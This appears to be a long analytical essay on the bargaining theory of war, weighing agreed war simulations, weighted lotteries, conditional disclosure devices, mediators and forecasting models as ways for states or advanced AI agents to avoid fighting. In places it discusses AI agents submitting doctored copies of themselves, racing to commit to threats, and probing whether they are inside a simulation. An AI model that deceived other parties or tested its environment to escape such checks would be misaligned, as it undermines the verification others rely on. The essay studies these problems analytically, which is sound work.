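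Courts also try to decide cases without regard to who is stronger. They don't entirely succeed, since money buys better lawyers, and some economists model a trial as a contest in which effort determines the winner, which is closer to war. In a contest model by Farmer and Pecorino, a defendant may turn down discovery even when it is free. A defendant that doesn't know the plaintiff's damages assumes that any plaintiff who refuses its offer has a large claim, and it fights hard. A plaintiff with a small claim fears this and accepts less. If the defendant learned that the claim was small, it would no longer have a reason to fight hard and would have to offer more. For the same reason, an armed agent might avoid learning whether its opponent is weak.

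The largest difference from a lawsuit is that the loser may be able to ignore the ruling. In the running example, suppose a court decides on the merits that a strong B deserves 30. B expects 60 from war, so it will ignore the ruling and fight unless someone stronger enforces it. Without enforcement, both sides would obey only an award that gives B between 60 and 80, which is the same range they could have bargained over without a court. To choose such an award, the judge would have to estimate how the war would go.

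## Replacing a war with an agreed simulation of it

A judge who could forecast a war could offer armed agents a settlement at least as good for each of them as fighting. Some writers on advanced AI think such forecasts would end war between sufficiently rational agents. They argue that two such agents would agree on how a war would probably go and divide the prize accordingly. If they couldn't agree on a forecast, they could simulate the war and accept the result. The argument is mostly about future systems with their own goals, but two states that trusted the same simulator could do the same.

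Critics reply that this proposal ignores both of Fearon's explanations for war. A side with reasons to hide its strength also has reasons to avoid a procedure that reveals it, and a side that loses the simulation may not accept the loss. The optimists answer that sufficiently rational agents would find a way to bind themselves, since both would gain by it. But Fearon's gunslingers would also both gain from a binding promise, and they still have no way to make one.

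### A lottery with the odds of the war

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives the simplest version of the idea. Two countries dispute a territory worth d to each of them. The first would win a war with probability p, and war would cost each side c. Fighting is therefore worth pd − c to the first country and (1 − p)d − c to the second. If both trust a simulator in which the first country wins a fraction p of the runs, they can instead run it once and give the whole territory to the winner. This is worth pd to the first country and (1 − p)d to the second, so each saves c.

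In the running example, when B is strong, d = 100, p = 0.3 and c = 10. War is then worth 20 to A and 60 to B, and the simulator is worth 30 to A and 70 to B.

Clifton credits the argument to Powell (2006), *War as a Commitment Problem*. Powell was answering the claim that states fight over some things, such as holy places, because they can't divide them. He points out that war doesn't divide them either. It gives the whole prize to one side or the other with some probability, and destroys part of its value. A lottery with the same probabilities and no destruction must be better for both sides. This holds even for leaders who enjoy gambling, because the lottery offers them the same gamble as the war, and it holds when striking first brings a large advantage. In each case both sides prefer some peaceful agreement to war, and the difficulty is that one of them may later break it.

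If both sides know the odds of winning, they don't need a simulator and can flip a weighted coin instead. A simulator is useful when they don't know the odds or disagree about them. Clifton's example assumes that both sides already agree on the odds, so it doesn't cover disagreement that comes from private information. Clifton recognises this, and concludes that private information and the difficulty of committing credibly remain the most plausible causes of war between rational agents.

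### What the sides would agree to

In an agreed simulation, the sides choose a simulator, give it information about their forces, sign terms for every result it could produce, run it, and comply with the result.

To choose a simulator, the sides have to agree on which war to simulate, including when it starts, who attacks, whether allies join in and how long each side would keep fighting. The last is hard to decide because a simulated war destroys nothing. If each side commanded its own simulated army, neither would have any reason to stop before it was defeated, whereas most real wars end in a settlement as the losses mount. The simulator would have to include an estimate of how much each side minds its losses, or else treat every war as a fight to the finish.

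The sides also have to sign the agreement before they run the simulation, because once they know the result, the loser has no reason to sign and the winner has no reason to accept less than the result would justify.

The simulator could give them three different kinds of result. The table uses the numbers above, with A winning 30 percent of wars.

| Result | What it gives the sides | Who would gain by fighting afterwards |
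|---|---|---|
| A probability | Nothing yet, but they know that any share for A between 20 and 40 is better for both than war | Depends on the deal they reach |
| One random outcome | 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser | The loser, who could expect 20 from war if it is A and 60 if it is B |
| A settlement | 30 to A and 70 to B | Neither |

If the simulation gives the sides a probability of victory, they no longer disagree about who would win, but they still have to bargain over the 20 they save by not fighting. Each side also learns something about the other from that probability before either has promised anything.

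A settlement is the easiest result to sustain, because each side gets more than it could expect from war and has no reason to break the agreement unless the balance of power changes or a surprise attack would succeed. It requires a prize that the sides can divide, or a payment to the side that goes without it. If the sides want to leave something to chance, they can guarantee each what it could expect from war, 20 for A and 60 for B, and draw lots for the remaining 20.

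When the sides can't divide a prize and neither can pay the other for it, they can only settle peacefully by accepting a random outcome, which gives the loser more reason to fight than a division or payment would. Powell's lottery therefore shows that a better alternative to war exists in the case where the sides would find it hardest to keep their word.

### Whether both sides would sign

Suppose two sides, A and B, describe all their forces to a trusted third party, which works out each side's chance of winning and announces it. If A expected to win easily and the third party announces even odds, A can infer that B has a weapon A didn't know about. A can then delay the talks and search for the weapon. Once A has found a defence, the announced odds are out of date.

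Supporters of the idea answer that the sides could sign a treaty setting out what each will give up for every possible result, and only then reveal their secrets. If B wins the simulated war by using its hidden weapon, A learns about the weapon but still suffers the consequences of losing to it, as it would in a real war. Supporters argue that both sides should prefer this to fighting, however strong each of them is, because nobody dies and nothing is destroyed.

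This shows that the simulation is better than war, but a side that refuses to sign may not have to fight, and it might get more by bargaining. In the running example, suppose the simulator reveals B's type and the treaty divides the prize at the midpoint of the bargaining range. A then gets 70 if B is weak and 30 if B is strong. A could instead make one of its two final offers from that example, 20 or 60. If q is the chance that B is weak, the three options are worth the following to A.

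| | Value to A | At q = 0.4 | At q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate and split at the midpoint | 30 + 40q | 46 | 66 |
| Offer 20 and risk war | 20 + 60q | 44 | 74 |
| Offer 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A prefers the simulation only when q is between 1/4 and 1/2. If q is lower, A would rather secure peace at once with a high offer. If q is higher, A would rather gamble on the low offer, because it would keep 80 from a weak B instead of the 70 it would keep with the simulation. Without a simulation, A would gamble whenever q was above 1/3. The simulation would therefore prevent the gambles most likely to end in war, those with q between 1/3 and 1/2, when B is strong at least half the time. A would still risk war when q was above 1/2.

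A would sign if the treaty instead gave B only what it could expect from war, 20 if weak and 60 if strong. A would then get 80 or 40, at least as much as it would get by making either offer. But B would get none of the savings from avoiding war, and a weak B would get less than the 60 that a cautious A would offer. Dividing the prize in the proportions in which the war would be won is natural but not neutral. Each side compares that division with what it could get by bargaining, which depends on who can make a final offer.

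The third party could refuse to help anyone who won't sign fair terms for every possible result. That would prevent a sham treaty in which A collects the same amount whether it wins or loses, but it wouldn't stop A from declining to take part.

### Simulating the wrong war

An example from online debate about the idea shows a further problem. B has a secret weapon half the time. A can prepare for the weapon at a cost of 3, which makes it useless. If they fight, A always wins unless B has the weapon and A is unprepared, in which case each side wins half the time. The loser hands over 20 to the winner, and fighting also costs the winner 2 and the loser 10.

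B can attack at once, pay A 20 without a fight, or propose a simulation. If B proposes one, A can accept, fight, or prepare and then fight. The simulator assumes A is unprepared, so it awards A 20 if B is unarmed and tosses a coin if B is armed. A's average payoff from the coin toss is zero.

Suppose that every B proposes a simulation. If A accepts, it gets 20 half the time and an average of 0 the other half, for an expected payoff of 10. If A refuses, prepares and fights, it wins for certain and gets 20 − 2 − 3 = 15. A should therefore refuse, so sending every dispute to the simulator isn't stable. This holds even if A hasn't discovered the weapon, as long as the weapon might exist and preparing for it takes few resources.

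A does best to take 20 whenever B offers it, so an unarmed B offers it to avoid losing a war. Any B that proposes a simulation is then probably armed, and A responds by preparing for war and fighting. An armed B foresees this and attacks at once, while A is unprepared. Half of all disputes end in war, and on average A gets 7 and B loses 13. Both would do better if every dispute went to the simulator, with A getting 10 and B losing 10.

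Changing the award doesn't solve the problem. A will accept only if it gets at least 15 on average. It can get at most 20 from an unarmed B, so it needs at least 10 from an armed one. But an armed B loses only 6 on average by attacking at once, so it won't agree to give up more than 6.

The two sides compare the simulation with different wars. By proposing a simulation, B gives up a surprise attack and warns A, so A compares the simulation's award with a war for which it has prepared. B compares the award with the war it could start today. A simulator can model either war accurately, but the sides will use it only if the award is better for B than the surprise attack and better for A than the war after a warning.

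A would accept the simulation as it stands if preparing cost A at least 8, or if the chance that B was armed were no more than one in four. Like a demonstration of force, the simulation should therefore work better for revealing strength that an opponent can't quickly neutralise than for revealing a flaw in the opponent's software.

A could also solve the problem by binding itself in advance to accept any simulation B proposed and not to prepare for war in the meantime. B could then safely give up surprise, and A would expect 10 instead of 7. So the sides may need a binding promise just to start the simulation, in addition to the one they need to honor its result.

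### Why the loser might refuse, and what could bind it

The simulation doesn't change who would win a real war, so a side that loses an all-or-nothing draw can still expect the same payoff from fighting as it did before the draw. Powell compares this to companies that use arbitration to avoid the cost of a lawsuit. Arbitration helps them only if the loser can't then go to court or ignore the award.

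The loser may even be stronger than before. If A has just watched B win a simulated war with a hidden weapon, A can prepare for that weapon. In the secret-weapon example, A has to hand over 20 if it loses the coin toss. If it prepares and fights instead, it gains 15, so breaking the agreement leaves it 35 better off.

Each side could bind itself to the result by depositing something valuable that it forfeits if it refuses to comply. If the prize is worth 100, and A could expect 20 from war and B 60, then A's deposit must be worth more than 20 and B's more than 60. Otherwise the loser could do at least as well by fighting. The stronger side must therefore deposit more, but it can also take its deposit back by force more easily. Whoever holds the deposits must be able to resist both sides, and a third party that powerful might be able to impose a settlement without any simulation.

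AI agents might have other ways to commit to the result of a simulation. Clifton expects that their ability to modify themselves, build successors and verify parts of each other's internal workings will change what commitments they can make. For instance, two agents might build a successor together, each watching the other, then give it control of the disputed resources and instruct it to carry out the result. Neither would then have to trust the other to comply. If the agents acted for states, the commitment would again have to bind the states as well.

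The same ability could undermine the simulation. Clifton warns of commitment races, in which agents hurry to bind themselves to threats before their opponents do, like drivers in a game of chicken who throw out their steering wheels. An agent could bind itself to reject any treaty that gives it less than 90 percent of the prize, whatever the simulation shows. If its opponent has already made the same commitment, they will fight, though both know exactly how the war would go.

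### What people do when they can toss a coin instead

Economists have tested simple versions of Powell's lottery in the laboratory. In *Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014) had 180 students compete in pairs for a prize of 100 tokens. Each player bought chances to win, and both lost whatever they spent. The stronger player got more chances for the same money. In some sessions, the pair could avoid the contest by agreeing to toss a fair coin for the prize, and the computer enforced the result.

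In nearly equal pairs, the stronger player's spending counted for 1.5 times as much as the weaker player's. If both spent optimally, the contest would be worth 36 to the stronger player and 16 to the weaker, so both should prefer the coin flip, which is worth 50 to each. In unequal pairs, the stronger player's spending counted for four times as much. The contest would then be worth 64 to the stronger player and 4 to the weaker, so the stronger player should always refuse the coin flip.

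Nearly equal pairs used the coin 63 percent of the time, against a prediction of always, and unequal pairs used it 40 percent of the time, against a prediction of never. Because the predictions were at the extremes, any mistake would move the rates towards the middle. The stronger player in an unequal pair also had little to lose by accepting the coin, because the contest was worth only 14 more in theory and both players spent more in contests than the theory predicts. Over the session, the choices moved closer to the predictions. Having the coin available raised the two players' average combined earnings from 45 to 76 in nearly equal pairs and from 55 to 76 in unequal ones.

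This experiment shows how a procedure that ignores strength can fail. In the model, a player more than about 2.4 times as strong as the opponent should refuse a fair coin. In an unequal pair, a coin that gave the stronger player a 64 to 96 percent chance of winning would suit both players. That range includes the contest's own odds of 80 percent. The players had only a fair coin. A trusted simulator would in effect supply a coin with the right weights.

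*Parity Promotes Peace* interprets the oracle at Delphi as a way for Greek city-states to settle disputes while they were fairly evenly matched. On this reading, the oracle's answers to yes-or-no questions about politics were close to random, and cities had less use for it in politics once one power dominated Greece. The paper illustrates this interpretation with a hypothetical dispute between Athens and Sparta.

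A second experiment did not enforce the coin toss. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (2013), Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues paired 198 students of equal strength for thirty rounds. Either player could reject the result of the toss and start the contest. A loser who accepted the toss got nothing, while the contest was worth 25 to each player if both spent optimally, so in theory losers should never accept. The students played under one of three rules.

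| | Every pair sees the toss | The toss is free if both ask for it | The toss costs each player 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the pair saw the toss | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Losers who accepted the result | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Rounds without a contest | 54% | 41% | 20% |

More than half of the losers accepted the result of the toss, though nothing forced them to. Those who had paid for the toss were the most likely to accept it. Kimbrough and colleagues favor the explanation that paying showed a willingness to cooperate, which kept out players who didn't mean to comply. But the fee also deterred most pairs from using the toss, so it led to more contests overall. A fee for using a war simulator might have the same two effects.

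I expect the losers of a simulated war to comply much less than the students in Kimbrough and colleagues' experiment did. The students met the same partner thirty times, so a loser who accepted one bad result gave up about 25 but could gain about 25 in every later round if the partner did the same. Kimbrough and colleagues list reputation as one possible reason for their results, and they excluded the last round from the analysis partly because behaviour changed near the end. The prize was also worth only one dollar. A side that expects the winner of a war to eliminate it has no later rounds in which to benefit from complying. States with many smaller disputes between them are closer to the students' situation, and they might do well to try simulations on those disputes first.

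### Simulating the opponent's choices

A simulator can also predict what the agents will decide, instead of how their forces would perform. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), two AI agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by betraying whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Before they choose, a device runs copies of both agents through the same situation and shows the agents what the copies did.

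Running one simulation doesn't lead the agents to cooperate. The real agents know that they are real because they have seen a simulation and their copies have not. Nothing either agent does now can influence the other's choice, so both betray. The copies can predict this, so they have no reason to cooperate either.

Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the copies run a simulation too, in which the copies' copies run another, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1 percent, that the device refuses to run, which ends the chain. An agent that has seen several nested simulations can't tell whether it is real or part of a simulation that agents one level up are watching, and in this example the chance that it is real is only 1 percent. If each agent cooperates unless it has seen a betrayal, betraying will probably just lead the real agents to betray each other. Kovarik and colleagues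 prove that this is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly with no fixed end, in which cooperation can be stable.

This could help with compliance. Suppose the two agents in Clifton's example use such a device to watch themselves carry out the whole procedure, including the draw and the loser's response. A has lost the draw and is deciding whether to fight. If this is reality, fighting gains A 20. If it is a simulation, the real B will see that A doesn't comply and will refuse the draw, so the real A will get 20 from war instead of an average of 30 from the procedure. With a 1 percent chance that this is reality, A's expected gain from fighting is 0.2 and its expected loss is 9.9. Even B, which would gain 60 by rejecting a real defeat, should comply as long as the chance that the defeat is real is below one in seven. Kovarik and colleagues prove their result for games in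 which both players choose at the same moment, so this extends their argument, but the incentive is the same.

The result can be unfair. Repeated games have many stable outcomes, and in some of them one agent accepts regular exploitation because the alternative is worse. Kovarik and colleagues expect agents to use the device only if all of them consent, which should rule out outcomes that leave anyone worse off than without it. But if the dispute would otherwise lead to war, A could still get terms barely better than fighting.

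The method also depends on the agents being unable to tell simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues discuss the objection that a capable enough agent could always run some experiment to find out. An agent that commands real forces could check many facts, from the weather over a base to a message from an ally, and the simulation would have to get all of them right. The agent would gain a lot by finding out, because an agent that knows it has really lost is back in the position of Powell's loser. Each side would also have to hand over a complete, runnable copy of its agent, which few armed opponents would willingly do. Only the agents can be copied, so if a government can overrule its agent after a defeat, the other side learns little about what the government will do by watching the agent comply a hundred times.

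## Whether a simulation could be given true inputs and be believed

A simulated war can go wrong because the sides give it false information, or because it makes a bad forecast from true information. A side has a reason to exaggerate its forces, so its opponent will discount whatever it can't prove. The procedure therefore needs to give both sides a reason to provide true information, and then produce a forecast that both trust more than their own.

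### When silence looks like weakness

If B can prove what it discloses, there is a simple argument that it will tell the truth without being asked. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of it in 1981.

Suppose B's chance of winning a war is 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, and A thinks all five are equally likely. If A knows the true figure, the two settle at the midpoint of the bargaining range, where B's payoff is 100 times its chance of winning, so a B with a chance of 0.7 gets 70. If B keeps quiet, A offers the average of what the quiet types would get if A knew their chances. At first that average is 50, so a B with a chance of 0.7 proves its strength and gets 70. The average for the remaining four is 45, so a B with 0.5 or 0.6 proves its strength too. That leaves an average of 35, so a B with 0.4 does the same. Only a B with 0.3 still keeps quiet, so A can treat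 silence as proof that B has the lowest chance. Economists call this unraveling, and if it always worked, A would never need a war or a simulator to learn B's strength.

It fails when disclosure is expensive, or when A can't tell whether a silent B is hiding weakness or has no way to prove its strength. In the running example, suppose A thinks that B is weak with probability 0.3, so it offers 60 and there is no war. Now suppose half of all strong Bs can prove their strength, and settle at 70 when they do. The other half can't, perhaps because their strength lies in software that inspectors don't know how to assess. Weak Bs can't prove their weakness either, because nobody can show that they have no hidden forces. Out of 100 Bs, 35 prove that they are strong and 65 stay silent, of which 30 are weak. The probability A assigns to a silent B being weak rises to 0.46, above the one-third threshold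 for gambling. A therefore offers 20, and the 35 strong Bs without proof go to war, so letting some Bs prove their strength has raised the risk of war from zero to 35 percent.

Unraveling also requires B to gain from revealing its strength. When A makes a single final offer, a strong B that proves its strength gets 60, which is what it expects from fighting, so it has no reason to prove it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses this kind of relationship, in which the side that learns the other's secret will concede only the minimum. It finds that in some equilibria the side with the secret can end up worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

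Unraveling can also fail because the evidence that proves B's strength may show A how to hurt B, and this problem matters most for armed agents.

### Disclosing only to an opponent that has bound itself

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts a war example from Slantchev and Tarar. Side B's army may be strong or weak, and B has a weak point in one of two places. Side A can launch a sneak attack on either place whether or not there is a war. Inspectors assessing B's army would also learn where the weak point is.

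Suppose that if A hits the right place, A gains 15 and B loses 25, and if A hits the wrong one, A loses 20. A guess would lose A 2.5 on average, so A doesn't attack without knowing where to strike. If a strong B let the inspectors in, it would get a settlement of 70 and then lose 25 to the sneak attack, so it does better to keep them out and fight for 60. A weak B has no reason to invite them either, so A learns nothing. If A is confident enough that B is weak, it makes the low offer, and a strong B goes to war.

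DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution lets each side make its disclosure depend on what the other has committed to. Each side submits a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other side's device. Each device determines whether to reveal its owner's secrets and what its owner will do. In the example, B's device would reveal everything if A's device bound A to leave the weak point alone and to settle on terms that depend on B's strength. Otherwise, B's device would reveal nothing and carry out a punishment, such as going to war. A's device would work the same way.

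In the theorem, any outcome that the sides could reach together can be an equilibrium, provided that each type of each side expects at least as much as it could secure against its opponents' harshest punishment. That includes outcomes in which no value is wasted on fighting. An earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges covered devices that can bind their owners but can't verify secrets. It also required that no type could gain by claiming to be another type. This condition matters a great deal in a war, since a weak B always wants to pass for strong. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop it because their device reveals either the true type or nothing, so no type can make a false claim.

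By the theorem, a peaceful equilibrium exists, but the sides could still end up in a different one. In the running example, an A that is 90 percent sure B is weak would expect 74 from gambling on the low offer and only 66 from settling at the midpoint. A will therefore submit the cooperative device only if it expects B's device to fight otherwise. A could instead bind itself to the low offer and hope that B gives way. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that both sides choose their devices simultaneously and that each correctly anticipates the other's choice. They acknowledge that agents with different ideas of a fair outcome might fail to coordinate.

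The devices also have to avoid a loop in which each waits for the other to disclose first. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem avoids this by having each device cooperate only with one exact counterpart, but separately built agents would rarely match. In their more practical version, a program runs the other side's program to see what it would do. With a small probability it cooperates without checking, so the chain of programs running each other eventually stops. If that probability is 1 percent and the most anyone can win is 100, a program that cheats gains at most about 2. As in Kovarik and colleagues' nested simulations, the programs must not be able to tell how deep in the chain they are.

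DiGiovanni and Clifton describe this as an ideal standard, and say that neither present AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and powers of commitment it requires. An agent's commitments may be spread across a neural network's parameters in a form that another developer's agent can't read. Developers would probably have to coordinate while building their agents, which rival states are not inclined to do.

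### Inspecting a copy

A program that shows its code to an opponent may also show the secrets stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for an agent's strategy from its private information, so that the agent can show the code without the information. They also imagine two agents that each put a copy of itself in the same sealed box. The copies can read each other completely but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what the two devices have decided, and if a copy tries to send out something that the other side's device refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

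Both sides have to trust whoever built the simulation, and each has to know that the other put in a true copy of itself. B could submit a version that is bolder than the real B or falsely remembers having a larger army. A could ask to read B's code directly from the machine that B is using to negotiate, but that machine may hold a doctored version while the original runs elsewhere. Even a genuine copy doesn't show what B's other copies will do, including any that are offline and set to start later. A digital signature on the code would help only if a third party that both sides trust controlled the key.

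Optimists reply that agents much more capable than present ones may be able to verify copies in ways nobody can now foresee. But such agents may also find new ways to forge copies, and it isn't clear which ability would grow faster.

Copies are also better evidence about some secrets than others. A true copy of an agent with its own goals should show how much it minds losses and which promises it will keep, but its beliefs about its own forces are only as good as its information. An agent that acts for a state is even easier to mislead. The state could tell its agent that it has twice as many missiles as it does and then hand over a genuine copy, so someone would still have to count the missiles.

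### Computing on secrets

Secure multi-party computation is a cryptographic method for using secret inputs without any box. Suppose three countries want to know how many missiles they have between them without revealing their own numbers. Each splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each then adds up the parts it holds and announces the result. The three announcements add up to the total, and nobody has seen anyone else's number. More elaborate versions can perform any calculation, so in principle two opponents could run a war simulation without either seeing the other's inputs. DiGiovanni and Clifton think such methods might help to build their devices.

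Secure computation keeps the inputs private but doesn't make them true, so it has to go with inspection. It also can't hide what the result implies. If only two countries added up their missiles, each could subtract its own number from the total to find the other's. In the running example, A can infer from an award of 70 to B that B is strong, so A still has to commit to accepting the result before seeing it.

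B could also limit what A learns by revealing only part of what it knows. Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that unraveling works in the example with the weak point if B can prove its strength without showing where the weak point is. This is harder when B's strength comes from the secret itself, as with a software flaw that only B knows about.

### Mediators who keep secrets

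If nobody can verify B's claims, B can still make them privately to a mediator, who announces only a recommended settlement. But this can't always guarantee peace. If a procedure always led to peace, a weak B could claim to be strong without risk, so it would have to get as much on average as a strong B, which won't settle for less than 60. That would leave A with at most 40. A expects 20 + 40q from war, where q is the chance that B is weak. When q is above one half, that is more than 40, so no set of rules can guarantee peace. Fey and Ramsay prove general results of this kind in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, for any bargaining rules that leave both sides free to use force.

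A mediator can still make war less likely. Suppose q is 0.6, so B is weak in 60 of 100 disputes and strong in the other 40, and suppose any refusal means war.

| | The mediator reveals B's type | The mediator sometimes hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Bs that settle for 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Weak Bs that settle for 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Strong Bs that settle for 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Strong Bs that go to war | 20 | 10 |

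In both columns, a weak B does equally well by telling the truth and by lying. In the first, it gets 40 for telling the truth. If it lies, it gets 60 half the time and a war worth 20 the other half, an average of 40. In the second, it gets 50 on average either way. The strong Bs that fight keep the weak ones honest, and fewer have to fight if weak Bs get more for telling the truth.

A accepts a recommendation to give B 60 in the second column because it can't tell whether B is weak or strong. The two are equally likely, so A expects 40 whether it fights or agrees. If the mediator told A which Bs were weak, A would refuse to give them 60. Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani made the general argument in *Mediation and Peace* (2015), and found that a mediator who can only recommend may do as well as an arbitrator who can enforce. That is true here, since even an arbitrator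 couldn't get below ten wars in 100 without leaving A worse off than if it had fought.

The ten wars must still be fought, even though by then A has worked out that those Bs are strong and both sides would rather settle. If they could quietly reopen talks, a B could safely lie about its strength and the mediator's plan would fail. If A can make a final offer of its own, it does better without the mediator, because at these odds gambling on an offer of 20 is worth 56 to A, while the mediator's plan is worth 44. A trustworthy inspector would do more for peace than a discreet mediator, because no strong B would have to fight if A could verify its strength.

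### Abilities that may arrive too late

Clifton's post is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems about as capable as people across most kinds of work. It is part of a sequence by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, on when technical research could prevent wars between such systems. Clifton thinks AGIs may be much better than people at proving things to each other and making binding commitments, and gives three reasons why they might fight anyway.

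One is competition. An agent whose opponents can't read it could redesign itself or build a more transparent successor, but if that takes a long time, the agent may fall behind a rival that spent the time on weapons. Clifton thinks this is most plausible early on, when several developers have comparable systems.

AI systems could also become able to start a destructive war some years before they can inspect an opponent's inner workings, design a complete successor, or understand themselves well enough to foresee the conflict. In the meantime they would be little better than human governments at solving these problems. This timing problem looks to me like the most serious of the three, because fighting with ordinary weapons requires no new science, while verifying a copy of a neural network does.

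The last reason would apply even to very advanced agents. How hard a large and complex civilisation will fight may depend on too many details to summarise. An opponent could then find out only by simulating what the civilisation would do, which would take a lot of computation, and it might be unable to check that the details it had been given were real.

Clifton also suggests that agents whose commitments become only somewhat more credible may make more threats and lose more from conflict overall, even if perfect credibility and disclosure would eventually remove the problem.

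### How well anyone predicts wars

Even with honest inputs, the simulator has to be right about who would win. Political scientists usually measure relative power by the capability ratio, which compares two states' shares of resources such as population, steel and soldiers. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that this ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes end. They trained machine-learning models on the same data and produced a score that predicts an order of magnitude better. The improvement starts from a very low base, but it shows that the ratio leaves information in the data unused. Most military disputes never become wars, however, so the score is weak evidence of who would win a fight to the finish.

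Combat models are meant to predict the fighting itself. Many start from Lanchester's equations, which in their basic form treat each army's effectiveness as fixed. Their best-known success is the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2022 study explained over 99 percent of the variation there with one version of the equations. But two rival versions explained 90 and 94 percent, so a good fit doesn't show which equations are right. At Kursk in 1943, the basic equations failed, apparently because each army's effectiveness changed from day to day with the terrain and tactics.

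Liang and colleagues fit a modified model to both battles and predict each army's strength for the following day, with errors below 4 percent. Small errors are easy to achieve here, because if an army loses 1 percent of its soldiers in a day, a forecast of no losses is off by only about 1 percent. In its simplest setting, the model just predicts that the army will shrink by the same proportion as it did the day before. It also needs data from the start of the battle, so it can't help two opponents avoid that battle.

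Teagan (2025), in *Forecasting Russian Equipment Losses Using Time Series and Deep Learning Models*, found that some neural networks gave stable and consistent forecasts of Russia's equipment losses in the war in Ukraine. But a stable forecast can still be wrong, and a side's losses don't determine who wins.

Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, tested language models on 65 betting markets about whether one side would control a given place in Ukraine by a given date. Only three of the 65 resolved as yes, and the market overestimated Russia's chances by 3.5 percentage points on average. The models had to predict where the market price would go within a week. When English-language news moved a model's forecast towards a Russian capture, the move was wrong 64 to 72 percent of the time. A model trained on later data, which already knew the outcomes,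 was wrong just as often. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the bias in the other three models but didn't reliably make their forecasts more accurate.

Bias of this kind was less than a tenth of the models' total error. Still, it would be a serious problem for an agreed simulation, because Khandoga and colleagues trace it mainly to the texts that the models read. Two governments could run the same simulator on the reports each trusts and get different results, so they would have to agree on the sources as well as the program.

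Forecasts also fail when a war starts. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked several language models about the conflict between Iran, Israel and the United States as it began, giving them only the news published up to each point. On 27 February 2026, some of the models inferred from reported progress in the Geneva talks that Washington would prefer sanctions and diplomacy. The strikes on Iran came the next day. The models at first predicted that the fighting would be contained quickly, but predicted a longer war as more news came in. Li and colleagues found the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with many actors, and a simulated war depends on both. Human leaders, including Russia's in 1904, have sometimes done no better.

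Past wars are not a reliable test of a simulator built on a language model, because the model has read how they ended. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) shows that telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this, and recommends testing only on events after the model's training. Major wars are rare, so building a track record this way would take a long time. Some developers don't check their simulators against reality at all. *IFPV* (2026) notes that studies using language models as players or judges in war games may verify only that the text sounds plausible.

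None of these results gives an error rate for predicting the winner of a whole war, which is the number two sides would need.

### How wrong the simulator can be

Suppose A and B agree to divide a prize of 100 in proportion to each side's simulated chance of winning, and war would cost each of them 10. If B's true chance is 0.7, B expects 60 from war and will accept any award based on a simulated chance of at least 0.6. A expects 20 from war, so it will accept any award based on a simulated chance for B of up to 0.8. The simulator can therefore be wrong by up to 10 percentage points in either direction. If the error is larger, one side would rather fight than take the result, provided it knows the true odds and nothing binds it to the agreement.

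In general, the tolerable error is each side's cost of war as a share of the prize. The less war costs, the more accurate the simulator has to be. The table gives the share of awards that one side would rather fight than accept, assuming that the simulator is right on average and its errors follow a bell curve.

| Typical error (standard deviation) | War costs each side 3 | War costs each side 10 | War costs each side 30 |
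|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 55% | 5% | almost none |
| 10 points | 76% | 32% | 0.3% |
| 15 points | 84% | 50% | 5% |

A simulator that is usually within 10 points of the truth would be good enough for states that would lose cities in a war, but nearly useless when both sides would lose little by fighting. Two future AI systems that could fight mostly over data and networks, without losing much that they value, might need far more precision than any forecast of a war has achieved.

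An accurate result also has to persuade the side that it disappoints. In Blainey's situation, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.66, but a perfect simulator puts it at 0.3, and a settlement based on that figure gives A 30. By its own estimate, A expects 56 from war. With a weighted average of the two estimates, A would accept the 30 only if it gave the simulator at least 72 percent of the weight. A government might trust a program that much after watching it forecast a dozen border clashes correctly, but probably not when using it for the first time.

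## Whether faster learning makes conflicts shorter or more violent

Two governments that can't trust a simulator have to learn from the fighting itself. AI agents might help them learn faster in four ways. Battles could take less time, each battle could reveal more, a side could draw conclusions sooner from the same evidence, or a side could change its tactics sooner. The last is also a kind of learning, though not about who is stronger. These changes have different effects on a war's length, its intensity (for example, the harm done per week) and its total harm.

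The arithmetic below applies to any two opponents, but the evidence comes from human armies, and the debate about speed mostly concerns systems that fight for states.

### How many battles it takes

Suppose A starts at even odds about which side is stronger, and the stronger side wins each battle with probability p. By Bayes' rule, each victory for the stronger side multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by p/(1 − p), and each defeat divides them by the same amount. The logarithm of the odds therefore grows on average by

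(2p − 1) ln(p/(1 − p))

per battle. To be 95 percent sure, A needs odds of 19 to 1, whose logarithm is about 2.94.

| Stronger side's chance in each battle | Growth in log-odds per battle | Battles to reach 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 36 |
| 0.55 | 0.02 | 147 |

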